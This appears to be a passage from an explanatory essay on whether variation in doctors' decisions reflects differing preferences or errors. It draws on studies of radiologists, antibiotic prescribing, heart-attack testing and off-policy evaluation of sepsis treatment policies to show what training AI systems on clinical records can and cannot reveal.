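The gains in accuracy are less useful for telling preference from error. In the intensive care data, up to 120 adjustments were fitted to the decisions made during each patient's stay, so accuracy would probably have improved whatever caused the mismatch.

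The simulated decisions came from an expert who acted on information that the researchers later hid. In a real hospital, the 5.63 could also reflect clinicians' mistakes or differences in their values. The adjustments change the reward function, so the same adjustment may be needed for a patient whom Doctor B leaves untreated because of a lower *k*, a patient whom Doctor C misjudges, and a patient whose doctor may have seen a reassuring sign but not recorded it. The method measures how much hidden information would be required if the clinicians were right, but it cannot show that they were.

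### Three ways to spot a mistaken choice

Researchers can also collect evidence beyond the decisions themselves. Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Decisions Improvable*, compared three ways of doing this in experiments with more than 4,000 people and 74,000 decisions. They call a choice improvable if someone with the same information and goals, who could always find the best option, would have chosen differently.

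In a typical task, participants chose between $14 for certain and a 50% chance of $30. The certain amount was $1 less than the gamble's average payoff in about half of the tasks and $1 more in the rest. Someone who cared only about the average payoff would have chosen the certain amount about half the time, but participants chose it 74% of the time. The researchers wanted to know whether this caution was a preference or a mistake.

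The first method checks whether people understand their options. Participants filled in a table with the chance of each outcome and the amount it paid. Those who filled it in correctly chose the certain amount 75% of the time, compared with 67% for those who made errors, so misunderstanding did not seem to explain the cautious choices.

The second method treats low confidence as a sign of a mistake. The choices it identified as open to improvement were the ones that showed no caution.

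The third method is to look for the same pattern in similar tasks that have a right answer. In these tasks, every ticket in a bag paid the same amount, which participants had to calculate. Many avoided the option that resembled the gamble even when it paid more, which suggested that caution in the original tasks was also a mistake.

Bernheim and colleagues then examined why the methods disagreed. People often reported low confidence because the gamble might turn out badly or because they liked both options about equally. In the third method, many people wrongly thought that the tasks with a right answer involved risk, and the similarity was much weaker among those who understood the tasks. Checking people's understanding was the most reliable method, but it missed many clearly wrong choices.

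The participants were members of the public choosing between small sums, so the percentages may not apply to doctors, but the problem with confidence probably does. Doctor B might report low confidence about a patient with a 20% risk, because B's weight gives treating and not treating similar expected harms. Doctor C could be completely confident in the misreading. A hospital that used low confidence to find errors would then flag B and miss C's error.

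Asking both doctors to estimate the risk before they decide would work better here, since B would write 20% and C would write 8%. It would still miss a doctor who writes down the right risk and then does not use it.

### What each assumption allows

The table lists the main assumptions a developer could add to the records, what each would let the developer conclude, and what could go wrong.

| Added assumption | Conclusion it allows | What could go wrong |
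|---|---|---|
| Doctors want their patients to do well | Absurd goals, such as harming patients, can be ruled out | B and C still look alike |
| Doctors judge risks correctly apart from random error, and many patients are near the threshold | Each doctor's *k* | C's misreading looks like a *k* of 2.2 |
| Every doctor has the same known *k* | How far each doctor misjudges risk | B's lower *k* looks like a misreading |
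| Doctors ignore some information but judge risk correctly from the rest | Each doctor's *k*, with enough borderline decisions | A misreading of the information they do use still looks like a preference |
| Some characteristics affect risk but not values, and patients reach doctors by chance | Some doctors misrank patients, whatever else they knew about the risk | Unrecorded patient wishes can look like mistakes, and C passes the test |
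| Doctors are nearly optimal and share a goal | An estimate of how much information the record may be missing | B's preference and C's error both count as missing information |
| Doctors report the risk estimates they actually use | B can be told from C | Mistakes made after estimating the risk go unnoticed |

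## How much of the variation is preference and how much is error

Several economists have used assumptions of this kind to estimate how much preference and error each contribute to the variation. For pneumonia, skill seems to matter more than preference, especially for missed cases. For urinary infections, doctors' trade-off weights seem to differ more widely. The estimates also depend on what researchers count as variation, which is why one recent analysis of doctors' disagreements appears to contradict the rest.

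### Pneumonia on chest X-rays

Chan and colleagues analysed about 4.7 million chest X-rays that 3,199 radiologists read for emergency departments in the Veterans Affairs system between 1999 and 2015. An X-ray usually went to whichever radiologist was on call, so among patients who came to the same place at similar times, chance largely determined who read the image. The researchers checked this using 77 characteristics of the patients and their X-ray orders. They found small imbalances across all 104 sites and almost none at 44 of them, where the main results also held.

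The researchers could not check the positive diagnoses, because once a patient is on antibiotics, it is often impossible to tell whether the pneumonia was real. But untreated pneumonia tends to get worse and bring the patient back, so the researchers counted a miss when a patient had no diagnosis at the first visit but received one within the next ten days. The chance of a miss was 0.2% with a radiologist at the 10th percentile of miss rates and 1.8% with one at the 90th.

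Suppose two radiologists are equally skilled and one of them diagnoses pneumonia in one more patient. If that patient has pneumonia, this radiologist misses one case fewer, and if not, the number of misses stays the same. Each extra diagnosis should therefore change the number of misses by between −1 and 0 on average. In the Veterans Affairs data, however, radiologists who diagnosed more patients also missed more cases. Chan and colleagues repeated the analysis with 1,024 combinations of patient characteristics as controls and found the same pattern every time. If patients were assigned to radiologists by chance, the radiologists cannot all have been equally skilled. This conclusion doesn't depend on any model of how they make decisions.

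### Separating skill from preference

Putting numbers on skill and preference does require a model. In the one that Chan and colleagues used, each patient has an underlying severity and has pneumonia if it exceeds a level *v*. The radiologist sees only a noisy reading of the severity. Skill, *α*, is the correlation between the reading and the true severity, so it is 1 for a perfect radiologist and close to 0 for one who is guessing. The radiologist works out the patient's risk from the reading and makes a diagnosis if the risk is above 1/(1 + *k*). This is the same as diagnosing every patient whose reading is above a cut-off:

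cut-off = [*v* − √(1 − *α*²) × Φ⁻¹(*k*/(1 + *k*))] / *α*

Φ⁻¹ turns a probability into the matching point on a standard normal curve.

Radiologists' estimated skill averaged 0.85, and ranged from 0.76 at the 10th percentile to 0.93 at the 90th. On average, they treated a missed case as 6.71 times as bad as an unnecessary diagnosis, which gives a treatment threshold of 13%. This relative weight ranged from 5.60 to 7.91, so the thresholds ranged from about 15% down to 11%.

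The table puts these values into the formula for 100 patients, of whom 5.1 have pneumonia (the share that the model estimates).

| Radiologist | Skill (*α*) | Weight (*k*) | Patients diagnosed | Unnecessary diagnoses | Missed cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More skilled | 0.93 | 6.71 | 9.5 | 4.9 | 0.5 |
| Less skilled | 0.76 | 6.71 | 11.8 | 8.2 | 1.5 |
| More tolerant of risk | 0.85 | 5.60 | 9.9 | 6.0 | 1.2 |
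| Less tolerant of risk | 0.85 | 7.91 | 12.1 | 7.9 | 0.9 |

If two radiologists differ only in preference, meaning how much weight they give to avoiding missed cases, the one who diagnoses more patients misses fewer cases, whereas if they differ only in skill, the one who diagnoses more also misses more. Data on both diagnosis rates and miss rates can therefore separate skill from preference, but data on either rate alone could not.

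The less skilled radiologist in the table is right to diagnose more patients. When an X-ray looks fairly clear, a skilled radiologist can be confident that the patient is well, but a less reliable reading of the same image may leave a risk above the 13% threshold. If the hospital told the less skilled radiologist to diagnose only 9.5 patients per 100, as the more skilled one does, this would avoid about 2.0 unnecessary diagnoses but add about 0.33 missed cases, which at a weight of 6.71 are as harmful as 2.2 unnecessary diagnoses. Radiologists with no skill at all, however, should diagnose nobody, because their readings would leave every patient at a 5.1% risk, below the threshold.

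Chan and colleagues found that making all the radiologists use one cut-off would do more harm overall than letting each choose their own. Setting the best cut-off for each radiologist's skill would help only a little, and improving the skill of the least skilled radiologists would help much more.

### What the 39% and 78% mean

The researchers simulated giving every radiologist the same skill without changing their weights. Variation in diagnosis rates fell by 39% and variation in miss rates by 78%. Giving everyone the same weight instead reduced variation in diagnosis rates by 29% and had no significant effect on miss rates. These figures need not add up to 100%, because each simulation removes only one source of variation.

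The estimates were fairly stable between versions of the study. In September 2021, Chan, Gentzkow and Yu reported the same weights and the same shares for skill as in the version published in 2022. In another draft, they put skill's share of the variation in diagnoses at 44%.

The 39% cannot be read as the share due to error, or the 29% as the share due to preference. The model measures skill by how well radiologists rank patients, and assumes that they know how common pneumonia is and how reliable their own readings are. It would therefore classify someone like Doctor C, who ranks patients correctly but underestimates every risk, as skilled with a low *k*, so some of the 29% may be error. Some of the 39% is not error, because less skilled radiologists have good reason to diagnose more patients. A bias that every radiologist shared would not appear as variation, but it would distort the average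 weight of 6.71.

Preference also affects fewer patients here than one might expect from the 29%. Radiologists at the 10th and 90th percentiles of the weight would agree about every patient whose risk they both put below 11% or above 15%. A developer building a system to detect pneumonia would probably gain more from better readings than from debating the right weight.

More skilled radiologists tended to be older and to read more chest X-rays. They also wrote shorter reports and spent longer on them. Effort and practice may therefore account for some of the difference in skill.

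A much smaller study of ultrasound scans of the parotid, a salivary gland, shows a similar pattern. *Observable Classification Patterns and Diagnostic Uncertainty in Parotid Ultrasound* (2026) compares six examiners using *d*′, which measures the distance, in standard deviations, between an examiner's readings of malignant and benign cases. The best examiner scored 2.52. The two weakest scored 0.97 and 0.83, and they were also the most willing to call a case malignant. They may have been compensating for less reliable readings, but six examiners are too few to establish this.

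### Why comparing doctors can mislead

Researchers often use the chance assignment of patients to doctors to estimate the effect of a treatment. They compare patients whose doctors treat more often with patients whose doctors treat less often, and divide the difference in outcomes by the difference in treatment rates. Economists call the doctor an instrument, meaning something that affects the outcome only by changing the treatment.

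This method usually assumes monotonicity, meaning the doctor who treats more would treat everyone the other doctor would, plus some extra patients. The difference in outcomes then comes entirely from those extra patients. The two radiologists in the table who differ only in weight meet this condition. The less tolerant one diagnoses 2.15 more patients per 100 and misses 0.28 fewer cases, so each extra diagnosis prevents about 0.13 missed cases. This is consistent with the extra patients' risks, which are between 11% and 15%.

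The two clinicians who differ in skill rank patients differently, so they do not meet the condition. Per 100 patients, the less skilled one diagnoses pneumonia in 2.3 more and misses 1.0 more cases. Using the method would give an estimate that each extra diagnosis causes about 0.43 missed cases. This is wrong, because patients diagnosed with pneumonia are given antibiotics, which do not leave it untreated.

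Chan and colleagues got a similarly absurd result from the real data, even though the data passed the usual informal checks. Random assignment allowed a fair comparison between radiologists, but their extra diagnoses were still not a fair test of treatment.

### Antibiotics for urinary infections

A Danish general practitioner who suspects a urinary infection can send a urine sample to a hospital laboratory, but the result takes about three days. The doctor has to decide whether to prescribe antibiotics before it arrives. Because the laboratory tests the sample whatever the doctor decides, researchers can see which patients were infected, both treated and untreated. For patients with a laboratory test, this removes the problem of selective labels that limited the radiologist study.

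Ribers and Ullrich (2020), in *Machine Predictions and Human Decisions with Variation in Payoffs and Skill*, used these results to estimate the skill and preferences of 194 clinics. Because patients were not randomly assigned to clinics, they adjusted for differences between the clinics' patients using machine learning predictions of each patient's risk. The predictions were based on national records, including past prescriptions, hospital stays and the health of other household members.

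*Machine predictions and human decisions with variation in payoffs and skill* (Ribers and Ullrich, 2023), a later version, covers 36,972 consultations at 175 clinics. On average, clinics prescribed antibiotics immediately in 39% of cases, and 38% of patients had a bacterial infection. Although these rates nearly match, doctors often treated the wrong patients, prescribing to only 60% of those with an infection and to 26% of those without one.

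Prescribing antibiotics makes bacteria more likely to become resistant, which harms other people. In the model, the harm from leaving an infected patient untreated until the result arrives is 1, and the harm from a prescription is *β*. A doctor should prescribe when the risk of infection is above *β*, so *β* is the treatment threshold, and *k* equals (1 − *β*)/*β*.

| Version | Average *β* | Standard deviation of *β* | *k* at the average *β* |
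|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 0.56 | 0.13 | 0.79 |
| 2023 | 0.43 | 0.10 | 1.33 |

Both values of *k* are far below the radiologists' 6.71. If a Danish doctor leaves an infection untreated, treatment is delayed by about three days, while a patient with missed pneumonia goes untreated until someone finds the mistake, so the lower values don't mean that Danish doctors are less careful.

The clinics' preferences also seem to vary more. In the 2023 version, the thresholds one standard deviation below and above the average are 33% and 53%. The average patient's risk was about 38%, so many patients would fall in this range and be treated differently depending on the clinic's weight. Some of the spread is probably estimation error, because Ribers and Ullrich estimated the model separately for each clinic, from an average of 211 consultations.

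The model divides skill into how well doctors use the patient's recorded history and how well they use their own examination. In both versions, doctors relied more on the examination. In the 2023 version, about a fifth of the clinics appeared to make little use of the history. An AI system could supply this information without having to infer anyone's values.

### Changing the information or the preference

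Ribers and Ullrich estimated doctors' skill and preferences separately, so they could simulate changing one while holding the other fixed. In the first simulation, doctors received the machine-learning predictions. In the second, they put more weight on antibiotic resistance, as a tax on antibiotics might lead them to do. The later version of the paper repeats both simulations and adds a third that makes both changes.

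| Simulated change | Version | All early prescriptions | Prescriptions to uninfected patients | Infected patients treated early |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 2020 | −25.4% | −44.5% | −13.1% |
| Higher weight on resistance only | 2020 | −25.4% | −33.1% | −20.4% |
| Predictions only | 2023 | +3.5% | −3.9% | +8.3% |
| Higher weight on resistance only | 2023 | −8.1% | −11.8% | −5.7% |
| Both | 2023 | −8.1% | −20.6% | No change |

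In both versions, better information improved the match between prescriptions and infections, while raising the weight alone left more infected patients waiting. But the predictions alone cut the total number of prescriptions by a quarter in the 2020 version and slightly increased it in the 2023 version.

Between the two versions, the researchers changed how they modelled the examination, adjusted the risk predictions and used a slightly smaller set of clinics. The lower threshold probably contributed to the reversal, because more patients have a risk above 43% than above 56%. It is hard to say more because several things changed at once. I have more confidence in the broad finding that clinics differ in both skill and preference than in any particular value of *β*.

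These results also apply only to patients whose samples went to the laboratory. Doctors typically order the laboratory test when quicker tests are inconclusive, so the results may not hold for easier cases.

### Studies that allow only one kind of difference

Other well-known studies assume that doctors differ in only one way. *Negative Tests and the Efficiency of Medical Care* (Abaluck, Agha and colleagues, 2014) examines when emergency doctors order CT scans to look for pulmonary embolism, a blockage in a lung artery, usually a blood clot. Its data are 1.9 million emergency visits by patients on Medicare, the American public insurance programme for older people. Doctors who ordered the most scans had the lowest share of positive results. The paper explains this by giving each doctor a different threshold for testing, while assuming that all the doctors rank patients the same way.

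Under the paper's assumptions about costs and benefits, 84% of the doctors ordered scans whose expected costs exceeded the benefits. Ending this overtesting would halve the number of scans and raise the total net benefit of testing by 60%.

The doctors also gave the wrong weight to known risk factors. For example, they tested Black patients less often than others, although Black patients had a higher risk. They tested too many patients who had already been diagnosed with a condition that causes similar symptoms. Abaluck and colleagues estimated that weighting the recorded risk factors correctly would raise the net benefit of testing by more than 300%, about five times the gain from ending overtesting. Because the model gives all doctors the same ranking, this mistake explains none of the variation between them. An error can therefore do a great deal of harm without making doctors differ.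 (Mullainathan and Obermeyer found a related problem in testing for heart attacks, where doctors tested patients whose risk was predictably low.)

Currie and Macleod (2017), in *Diagnosing Expertise*, assumed the opposite in a study of births, that all doctors have the same preferences but differ in judgment and procedural skill. Doctors with better judgment perform fewer procedures on low-risk patients and more on high-risk ones, while doctors with better procedural skill perform more on all patients.

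A difference in procedural skill can look like a difference in preference. Suppose two surgeons care equally about every harm, but one causes half as many complications. If that halves the net harm of an unnecessary operation, the better surgeon's *k* doubles, say from 3 to 6, and the threshold for operating falls from 25% to 14%. A system that learned this lower threshold and applied it to the other surgeon's patients would recommend too many operations.

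We can't use either assumption to measure how much of the variation comes from preference, because each has the answer built in. If we modeled the radiologists as differing only in their thresholds, we would mistake the less skilled ones for cautious ones. The low thresholds in the CT study might also partly reflect lower skill. The doctors who had them tended to be less experienced, and less reliable judgment could have given them a good reason to test more.

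Doctors with low thresholds for testing or treating patients also tended to work in regions with high medical spending. The survey by Cutler and colleagues suggests that some of the difference between regions may come from doctors' beliefs about treatment. If doctors in high-spending regions overestimate how much a test or treatment helps, their low thresholds reflect a mistake, even though a model based on their decisions would classify them as a preference.

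### When doctors grade AI answers

*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) seems to suggest that differences between doctors hardly matter. It uses a dataset of 60,896 judgments by 186 doctors on whether an AI system's answer to a health question meets a particular criterion. Doctors disagreed in 22.5% of the 29,511 cases, where a case is one answer judged by one criterion.

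The researchers divided the variance in the judgments into three parts.

| Source | Share of variance |
|---|---|
| Which doctor gave the judgment | 2.4% |
| Which criterion the doctor applied | 15.8% |
| Everything else | 81.8% |

Borgohain and Mariathas describe the 81.8% as a case-level residual. Their model has no separate term for the case, so the residual includes real differences in the quality of the answers, doctors' different reactions to particular cases, and random error. It therefore does not measure the share of disagreement that comes from difficult cases.

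By a rough calculation, about 60% of the total variance comes from doctors disagreeing about the same case, and the other 40% comes from some cases passing more easily than others. If two doctors who judge the same case disagree 22% of the time, the average variance within a case is half of that, or 0.11, and the total variance is 0.18. Doctors' general strictness or leniency explains only about 4% of the disagreement.

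The analysis offers some evidence about why doctors disagreed. When a question lacked context or had ambiguous wording, the odds of disagreement were 2.55 times as high as when there was no uncertainty. The doctors may have filled the gaps with different assumptions, as they might when a medical record is incomplete. Real medical uncertainty had almost no effect (an odds ratio of 1.01). This is somewhat at odds with risk tolerance being the main cause, because risk tolerance should matter most when the right course is uncertain. But doctors may find it easy to agree that an answer should admit uncertainty, even if they would treat the patient differently.

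### How a small share can be a large difference

A doctor's identity can explain very little of the variance in single decisions even when doctors differ substantially. In the HealthBench analysis, doctor identity explains 2.4% of the variance, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 6.6 percentage points in how often doctors pass an answer. If leniency follows a normal curve, a doctor at the 90th percentile of leniency would pass about 84% of answers and one at the 10th percentile about 67%. Doctor identity also explained very little of the variance in the chest pain admissions that Coussens and Ly studied, even though doctors' admission rates differed widely.

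The share of variance explained by the doctor's identity can be tiny even if preference causes every disagreement. Suppose Doctors A and B see equal numbers of similar patients and judge every risk perfectly. A treats 30% of patients and B treats 20%, because 10% have risks between the two doctors' thresholds. The doctor's identity explains only 1.3% of the variance in treatment, even though all the disagreement comes from the doctors' different values of *k*. Most of the variance comes from differences in how sick the patients are.

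An average across all cases can also hide preferences with opposite effects. A cautious doctor might be strict about whether an answer sends a patient to hospital and lenient about whether it contains too many warnings. These tendencies could cancel out in the overall pass rate and be counted in the 81.8%.

The radiologist study looks much like HealthBench on the same scale. The gap between diagnosis rates of 8.9% and 12.3% implies that differences between radiologists explain only about 0.2% of the variance in single diagnoses. The 39% due to skill is instead a share of the variation between radiologists' overall diagnosis rates. Single decisions are very noisy, but much of the noise cancels out over many patients. If each radiologist reads 1,000 X-rays, differences in their tendencies account for about two-thirds of the variation in recorded diagnosis rates.

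For the same reason, consistent differences between doctors can influence an AI system trained on many records much more than you would expect from their share of the variation in single decisions.

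## Whether patient outcomes can show who was right

The studies of radiologists and urinary infections could separate skill from preference only with a model of how doctors decide. Outcome-linked validation depends less on such models. It checks a decision or a learned policy against what later happened to patients rather than what clinicians chose. For example, if doctors leave a group of patients untested and many of them have heart attacks within a month, the group was not low-risk, whatever the doctors believed. The check needs groups because one patient's outcome is weak evidence of whether a decision was right.

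### Selective labels

One obstacle is selective labels: researchers see test results only for the patients whom doctors chose to test. Suppose 100 emergency patients have identical records. A doctor notices that 20 of them are grey and sweating, tests those 20, and finds 6 heart attacks. An algorithm trained on the test results learns that patients with this record have a 30% risk, so it predicts 24 heart attacks among the 80 untested patients. But those patients looked well, so there may be only one or two. Anyone who trusted the algorithm would wrongly conclude that the doctor had missed most of the heart attacks.

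The Danish study of urinary infections avoided the problem of missing results. When researchers can't avoid it, they can set limits on what the missing results could have been, as Rambachan does, or look for later events that a missed disease would cause.

### Testing for heart attacks

The best example of using later events is *Diagnosing Physician Error* (Mullainathan and Obermeyer, 2019), a study of 246,265 emergency visits to a large, highly ranked American hospital between 2010 and 2015. Doctors decided whom to test for a blocked coronary artery, using a stress test or catheterisation, in which a cardiologist passes an instrument into the heart's arteries. They ordered a test in 2.9% of visits. After 14.6% of those visits, the patient received a stent or bypass surgery, which the researchers counted as a positive result.

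The researchers trained an algorithm on 16,405 variables available at the start of the visit to predict whether a test would be positive. They used it only to flag groups of patients whose care looked doubtful, then checked what had happened to those patients, because they did not treat disagreement between the algorithm and a doctor as proof of a mistake. A worse algorithm would have flagged fewer real problems, but the researchers could still have used the outcomes to tell which flags were right.

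For tested patients, the test results themselves provide the check. The table divides the tests in a held-back sample into fifths by predicted risk.

| Predicted risk | Share of all such patients tested | Positive tests | Cost per life-year gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | 1.2% | 1.1% | $1,352,466 |
| Second | 1.7% | 3.6% | $318,603 |
| Third | 4.7% | 7.0% | $192,482 |
| Fourth | 8.8% | 16.8% | $114,146 |
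| Highest fifth | 38.3% | 42.9% | $46,017 |

Testing as a whole cost $89,714 per life-year, below a common cost-effectiveness limit of $150,000, but 62% of tests exceeded that limit.

Because untested patients have no test results, the researchers followed them for 30 days and counted deaths, dangerous heart rhythms, and late diagnoses of heart attack confirmed by a blood test. Of all untested patients, 1.1% had such an event. In the two highest of ten risk groups, 8.3% did, which is above the 2% threshold for considering a test in widely used clinical rules.

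Doctors might have recognised the danger and judged these patients too frail for invasive treatment. The researchers had already excluded patients with such a reason on record. As a further check, they removed everyone who had received an electrocardiogram (ECG), a cheap recording of the heart's electrical activity that doctors order on the slightest suspicion of a heart problem. Among the highest-risk patients who remained, whose doctors do not seem to have suspected heart trouble, 4.3% still had an event.

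The last piece of evidence comes from comparing shifts that tested more with shifts that tested less, since chance largely determined which staff were on duty when a patient arrived. Patients on high-testing shifts did no better on average. But among the highest-risk fifth, mortality over the next year was 2.5 percentage points lower on the highest-testing shifts than on the lowest-testing ones, or about a third lower.

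The direction of this result is more convincing than its size. In one of the paper's examples, high-risk patients who arrived on a Monday evening had a 19.9% chance of a test on high-testing shifts and a 16.8% chance on low-testing ones. If three extra tests per 100 patients prevented 2.5 deaths, nearly every extra test saved a life, which is hard to believe. Ranking the shifts another way gives a testing gap of 26.5 percentage points, which implies about one life saved for every ten extra tests. Staff who test more may also differ in skill, a problem that made comparisons between radiologists misleading. However, lower-risk patients did not benefit from high-testing shifts, and they probably would have if those shifts simply gave better care.

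### Why over-testing and under-testing together point to error

Over-testing alone would be weak evidence of error. Doctors may earn a fee for each test, or consider a missed heart attack 200 times as bad as an unnecessary test. Either would lower their risk threshold for testing, so they would test many low-risk patients as well as the high-risk ones. Similarly, under-testing alone could come from a high threshold.

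As with Doctor D, no single threshold explains both the decision to test some patients and the decision to leave others untested, if the doctor's beliefs are accurate. Testing patients whose results are positive 1.1% of the time implies a *k* of at least 90. Leaving high-risk patients untested implies a *k* of at most 11.5 if about 8% of them were having a heart attack.

This argument works better for one doctor than for a whole hospital. A very cautious doctor and a very risk-tolerant one could both judge risk perfectly and still produce over-testing and under-testing between them. In that case, though, doctors on low-testing shifts should mainly have tested fewer low-risk patients, but they tested fewer patients at every level of risk. They tested 0.4% of the lowest-risk patients and 5.8% of the highest-risk ones, compared with 3.0% and 32.3% on high-testing shifts.

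The pattern of mistakes also looks more like misjudgment than a difference in values. Patients with chest pain were 16 percentage points more likely to get a test than other patients with the same predicted risk. The formula that best predicted whom doctors tested used 49 variables, while the one that best predicted test results used 224, so doctors seem to have judged risk too simply. Rambachan's caveat still applies, since a doctor who had some reason to weigh the harms differently for patients with chest pain would leave the same records.

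### The electrocardiogram check

The main algorithm did not use ECGs, because most patients never had one. In an appendix to the study (2021), Mullainathan and Obermeyer report that it predicted 2,797 positive tests among untested patients, while doctors had found 255 among the patients they tested. If these predictions were right, doctors would have been missing 91.6% of all heart attacks, which is not plausible.

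The researchers next gave the algorithm the ECG recordings of patients who had them. The predicted risk fell for about 98% of these patients, including every untested patient in the highest-risk group. The algorithm had learned from tested patients, whom doctors had chosen partly because their ECGs looked worrying, so it had overestimated the risk for untested patients. Doctors also used the ECG sensibly, since patients with ST elevation, an ECG abnormality, were 7 percentage points more likely to be tested and, if tested, 25 points more likely to test positive.

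Hidden information therefore explains much of the disagreement between the doctors and the algorithm, but not all of it, because many of the untested high-risk patients did go on to have cardiac events. Still, a developer who trained a system on test results and skipped this check would probably send far too many people for invasive tests. The ECG is also only one of the things a doctor sees, and most of the others leave no recording that a developer could add later.

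### Whether doctors know something the record lacks

Researchers can test for hidden information without knowing what it is. Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing for Human Expertise*, did so with a four-step test on data from 3,617 emergency patients with bleeding in the digestive tract. Doctors had to decide whether to admit each patient, and their decisions could be compared with a standard risk score based on nine recorded characteristics.

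1. Pair up patients who are identical on all nine characteristics.
2. In each pair, swap the two admission decisions with a probability of one half.
3. Count the wrong decisions, meaning admissions of patients who had no serious problem and discharges of patients who did.
4. Repeat the swapping 1,000 times. If doctors know nothing useful beyond the nine characteristics, their real decisions should look no better than the shuffled ones.

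In 500 pairs of identical patients, swapping the two patients' decisions would have added errors in 21 pairs and removed them in 2. It would have made no difference in the rest, because both patients had received the same decision or had the same outcome. None of the 1,000 shuffled datasets had as few errors as the doctors' real decisions.

This result does not depend on anyone's trade-off weight. A swap matters only when the doctors admitted one patient and discharged the other, and only one of the two had a serious problem. Admitting the patient with the problem instead of the other avoids both a missed case and an unnecessary admission, so it is better at any *k*.

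The doctors passed the test even though a simple rule arguably made better decisions. Admitting everyone with a score above 1 caught 98% of serious cases and sent home 33% of the other patients. The doctors caught 99% of serious cases and sent home 24% of the others. So a system can be more accurate than doctors and still lack something they know. But the doctors' extra knowledge may be modest. When Alur and colleagues added doctors' decisions to an algorithm's predictions in their 2024 paper, the average error did not fall significantly.

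The test also assumes that admission doesn't affect the outcome. That is only roughly true here, since an urgent procedure in hospital counts as a serious problem and patients sent home can't have one. This is less of a concern because a specialist, not the emergency doctor, usually decided on the procedure, and because the researchers could see whether discharged patients came back.

Even real knowledge is useful only if it changes what someone does. Suppose a doctor's impression lowers a patient's estimated risk from 40% to 20%. Someone with a *k* of 3 would then withhold treatment, but someone with a *k* of 7 would treat either way. Shah, Mandal and Azhar (2026), in *Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value*, tested this with five radiologists and an X-ray model on five conditions. When both kinds of mistake counted equally, readings that improved the model's predictions more also tended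 to improve decisions more, with an average correlation of 0.48. When an unnecessary treatment counted five times as much as a missed case, the same readings changed no decisions in 18 of the 25 combinations of radiologist and condition.

### Evaluating a policy nobody has followed

Whether to test for a heart attack is a single decision, but a sepsis policy involves a new decision every few hours. No patient in the records was treated under the policy, so researchers have to estimate its results from patients whose doctors' decisions happened to match it.

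The standard method is importance sampling. It gives each patient's history a weight and then averages the weighted outcomes:

weight = product, over all decisions, of (probability of the recorded action under the new policy / probability under the clinicians' policy)

estimated value = average of (weight × outcome)

Suppose clinicians give a drug to half of all patients, and the new policy gives it to everyone. After one decision, each treated patient has a weight of 1/0.5 = 2 and each untreated patient has a weight of 0, so the treated patients stand in for the untreated ones. With enough data, the weighted average outcome will be close to the true average under the new policy, provided that the record contains everything that influenced both the treatment and the outcome.

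Long sequences of decisions are hard to evaluate because the weights multiply. If clinicians match the new policy half the time, about one history in 1,000 matches over ten decisions and one in a million over twenty. Of 10,000 patients, about ten would count after ten decisions, each with a weight of 1,024, and probably none after twenty. Even if clinicians match the policy 90% of the time, only 12% of histories match over twenty decisions.

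In a sepsis dataset that Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018) examined in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, an average of only 25 of the 3,855 test patients had any weight in evaluating the learned policy. Their stays were also unusually short, at about four decisions compared with 13 for patients in general. For a policy of always choosing the doctors' most common action, only 167 patients had any weight. By one estimate, the best policy was never to treat anyone, because the only patients who matched it were well enough to need no treatment.

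Researchers can make the estimates steadier in several ways, each with a drawback. Weighted importance sampling, which Komorowski and colleagues used for the AI Clinician, rescales the weights so that a few patients dominate less, but introduces some bias. Another approach is to model how patients respond and calculate the policy's value from that model. In the sepsis data, such a model overestimated the value so much that its estimate implied no deaths. Doubly robust methods combine a model with importance weights, and Gottesman and colleagues found that they retained some of the model's overestimation. *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2026) warns that agreement between such methods is useful as a diagnostic but does not justify ignoring the assumptions they share.

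The other evidence for the AI Clinician, that patients did best when their actual doses matched its recommendations, is no more reliable. Gottesman and colleagues found much the same pattern for a policy that chose doses at random and for one that never treated. Most of the recommended doses were close to zero on the scale of the comparison, so the patients whose doses differed most from them were mainly those given large doses. Doctors give larger doses to sicker patients, who die more often.

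More recent studies have the same difficulties. *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (2026) reports an effective sample size of 1.0 for one learned policy tested on 500 patients, so a single patient carried almost all the weight. The effective sample can also be small when treatment histories are short. *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (Rhee, 2026), a study of drugs to prevent clots after a stroke, had just two decisions and 44,894 patients, but its effective sample was only about 94 patients, partly because some of the six treatment options were rare.

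Rhee therefore relied on a model-based method, which at first suggested that the learned policy was better than the doctors (*p* = 0.0002 with one reward function). The reward came mainly from patients' disability three months after the stroke, which depends heavily on the stroke's initial severity. Rhee adjusted for this by predicting each patient's outcomes from their condition on arrival and rewarding the policy only for doing better than predicted. The apparent gain fell by three-quarters and was no longer statistically significant (*p* = 0.291). The adjustment may also have removed some of the real effect of treatment, but Rhee estimates that it removed about a quarter, too little to explain the fall.

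Gottesman and colleagues recommend evaluating policies that stay close to what doctors already do, because more of the records then contribute to the estimate. This is sensible, but for the same reason, past records are least informative about the policies that would change care the most.

### What randomised trials add

A randomised trial splits patients at random into two groups, and doctors receive a system's advice for only one of them. The groups should therefore be alike on average, even in ways nobody recorded. Every patient in the advice group counts towards the result, however many decisions the policy makes. The trial also measures the effect of the advice as doctors use it, including when they ignore it.

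Trials can support studies of past records as well as replace them. Mullainathan and Obermeyer assumed that prompt treatment reduces the harm from a blockage by 25%, an estimate they took from trials that randomised how patients were tested. They needed this estimate to calculate the cost per life-year. They consider their case for testing more high-risk patients about as strong as it could be without a dedicated trial.

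A trial needs about 12,000 patients to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in mortality from 20% to 18% at the usual 5% significance level. Smaller trials can measure something easier than deaths, but we learn less about patients from them. In the order-recommender trial, for instance, a panel rated doctors' orders for simulated cases. The vasopressin trial involves real patients but no learned policy.

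### Choices that outcomes cannot rank

Outcomes can show that a choice is worse on every count. In the heart-attack study, about one test in 100 was positive in the lowest-risk fifth, while 8.3% of untested patients in the highest-risk groups had a serious event within a month. Moving some tests from low-risk to high-risk patients would almost certainly find more blockages without adding any tests, which is an improvement at any *k*. Outcomes alone can't settle how many tests the hospital should do in total, because that also depends on the dollar limit used to judge value. At $150,000, 62% of tests were poor value, but at $500,000 only the lowest-risk fifth would be poor value on average.

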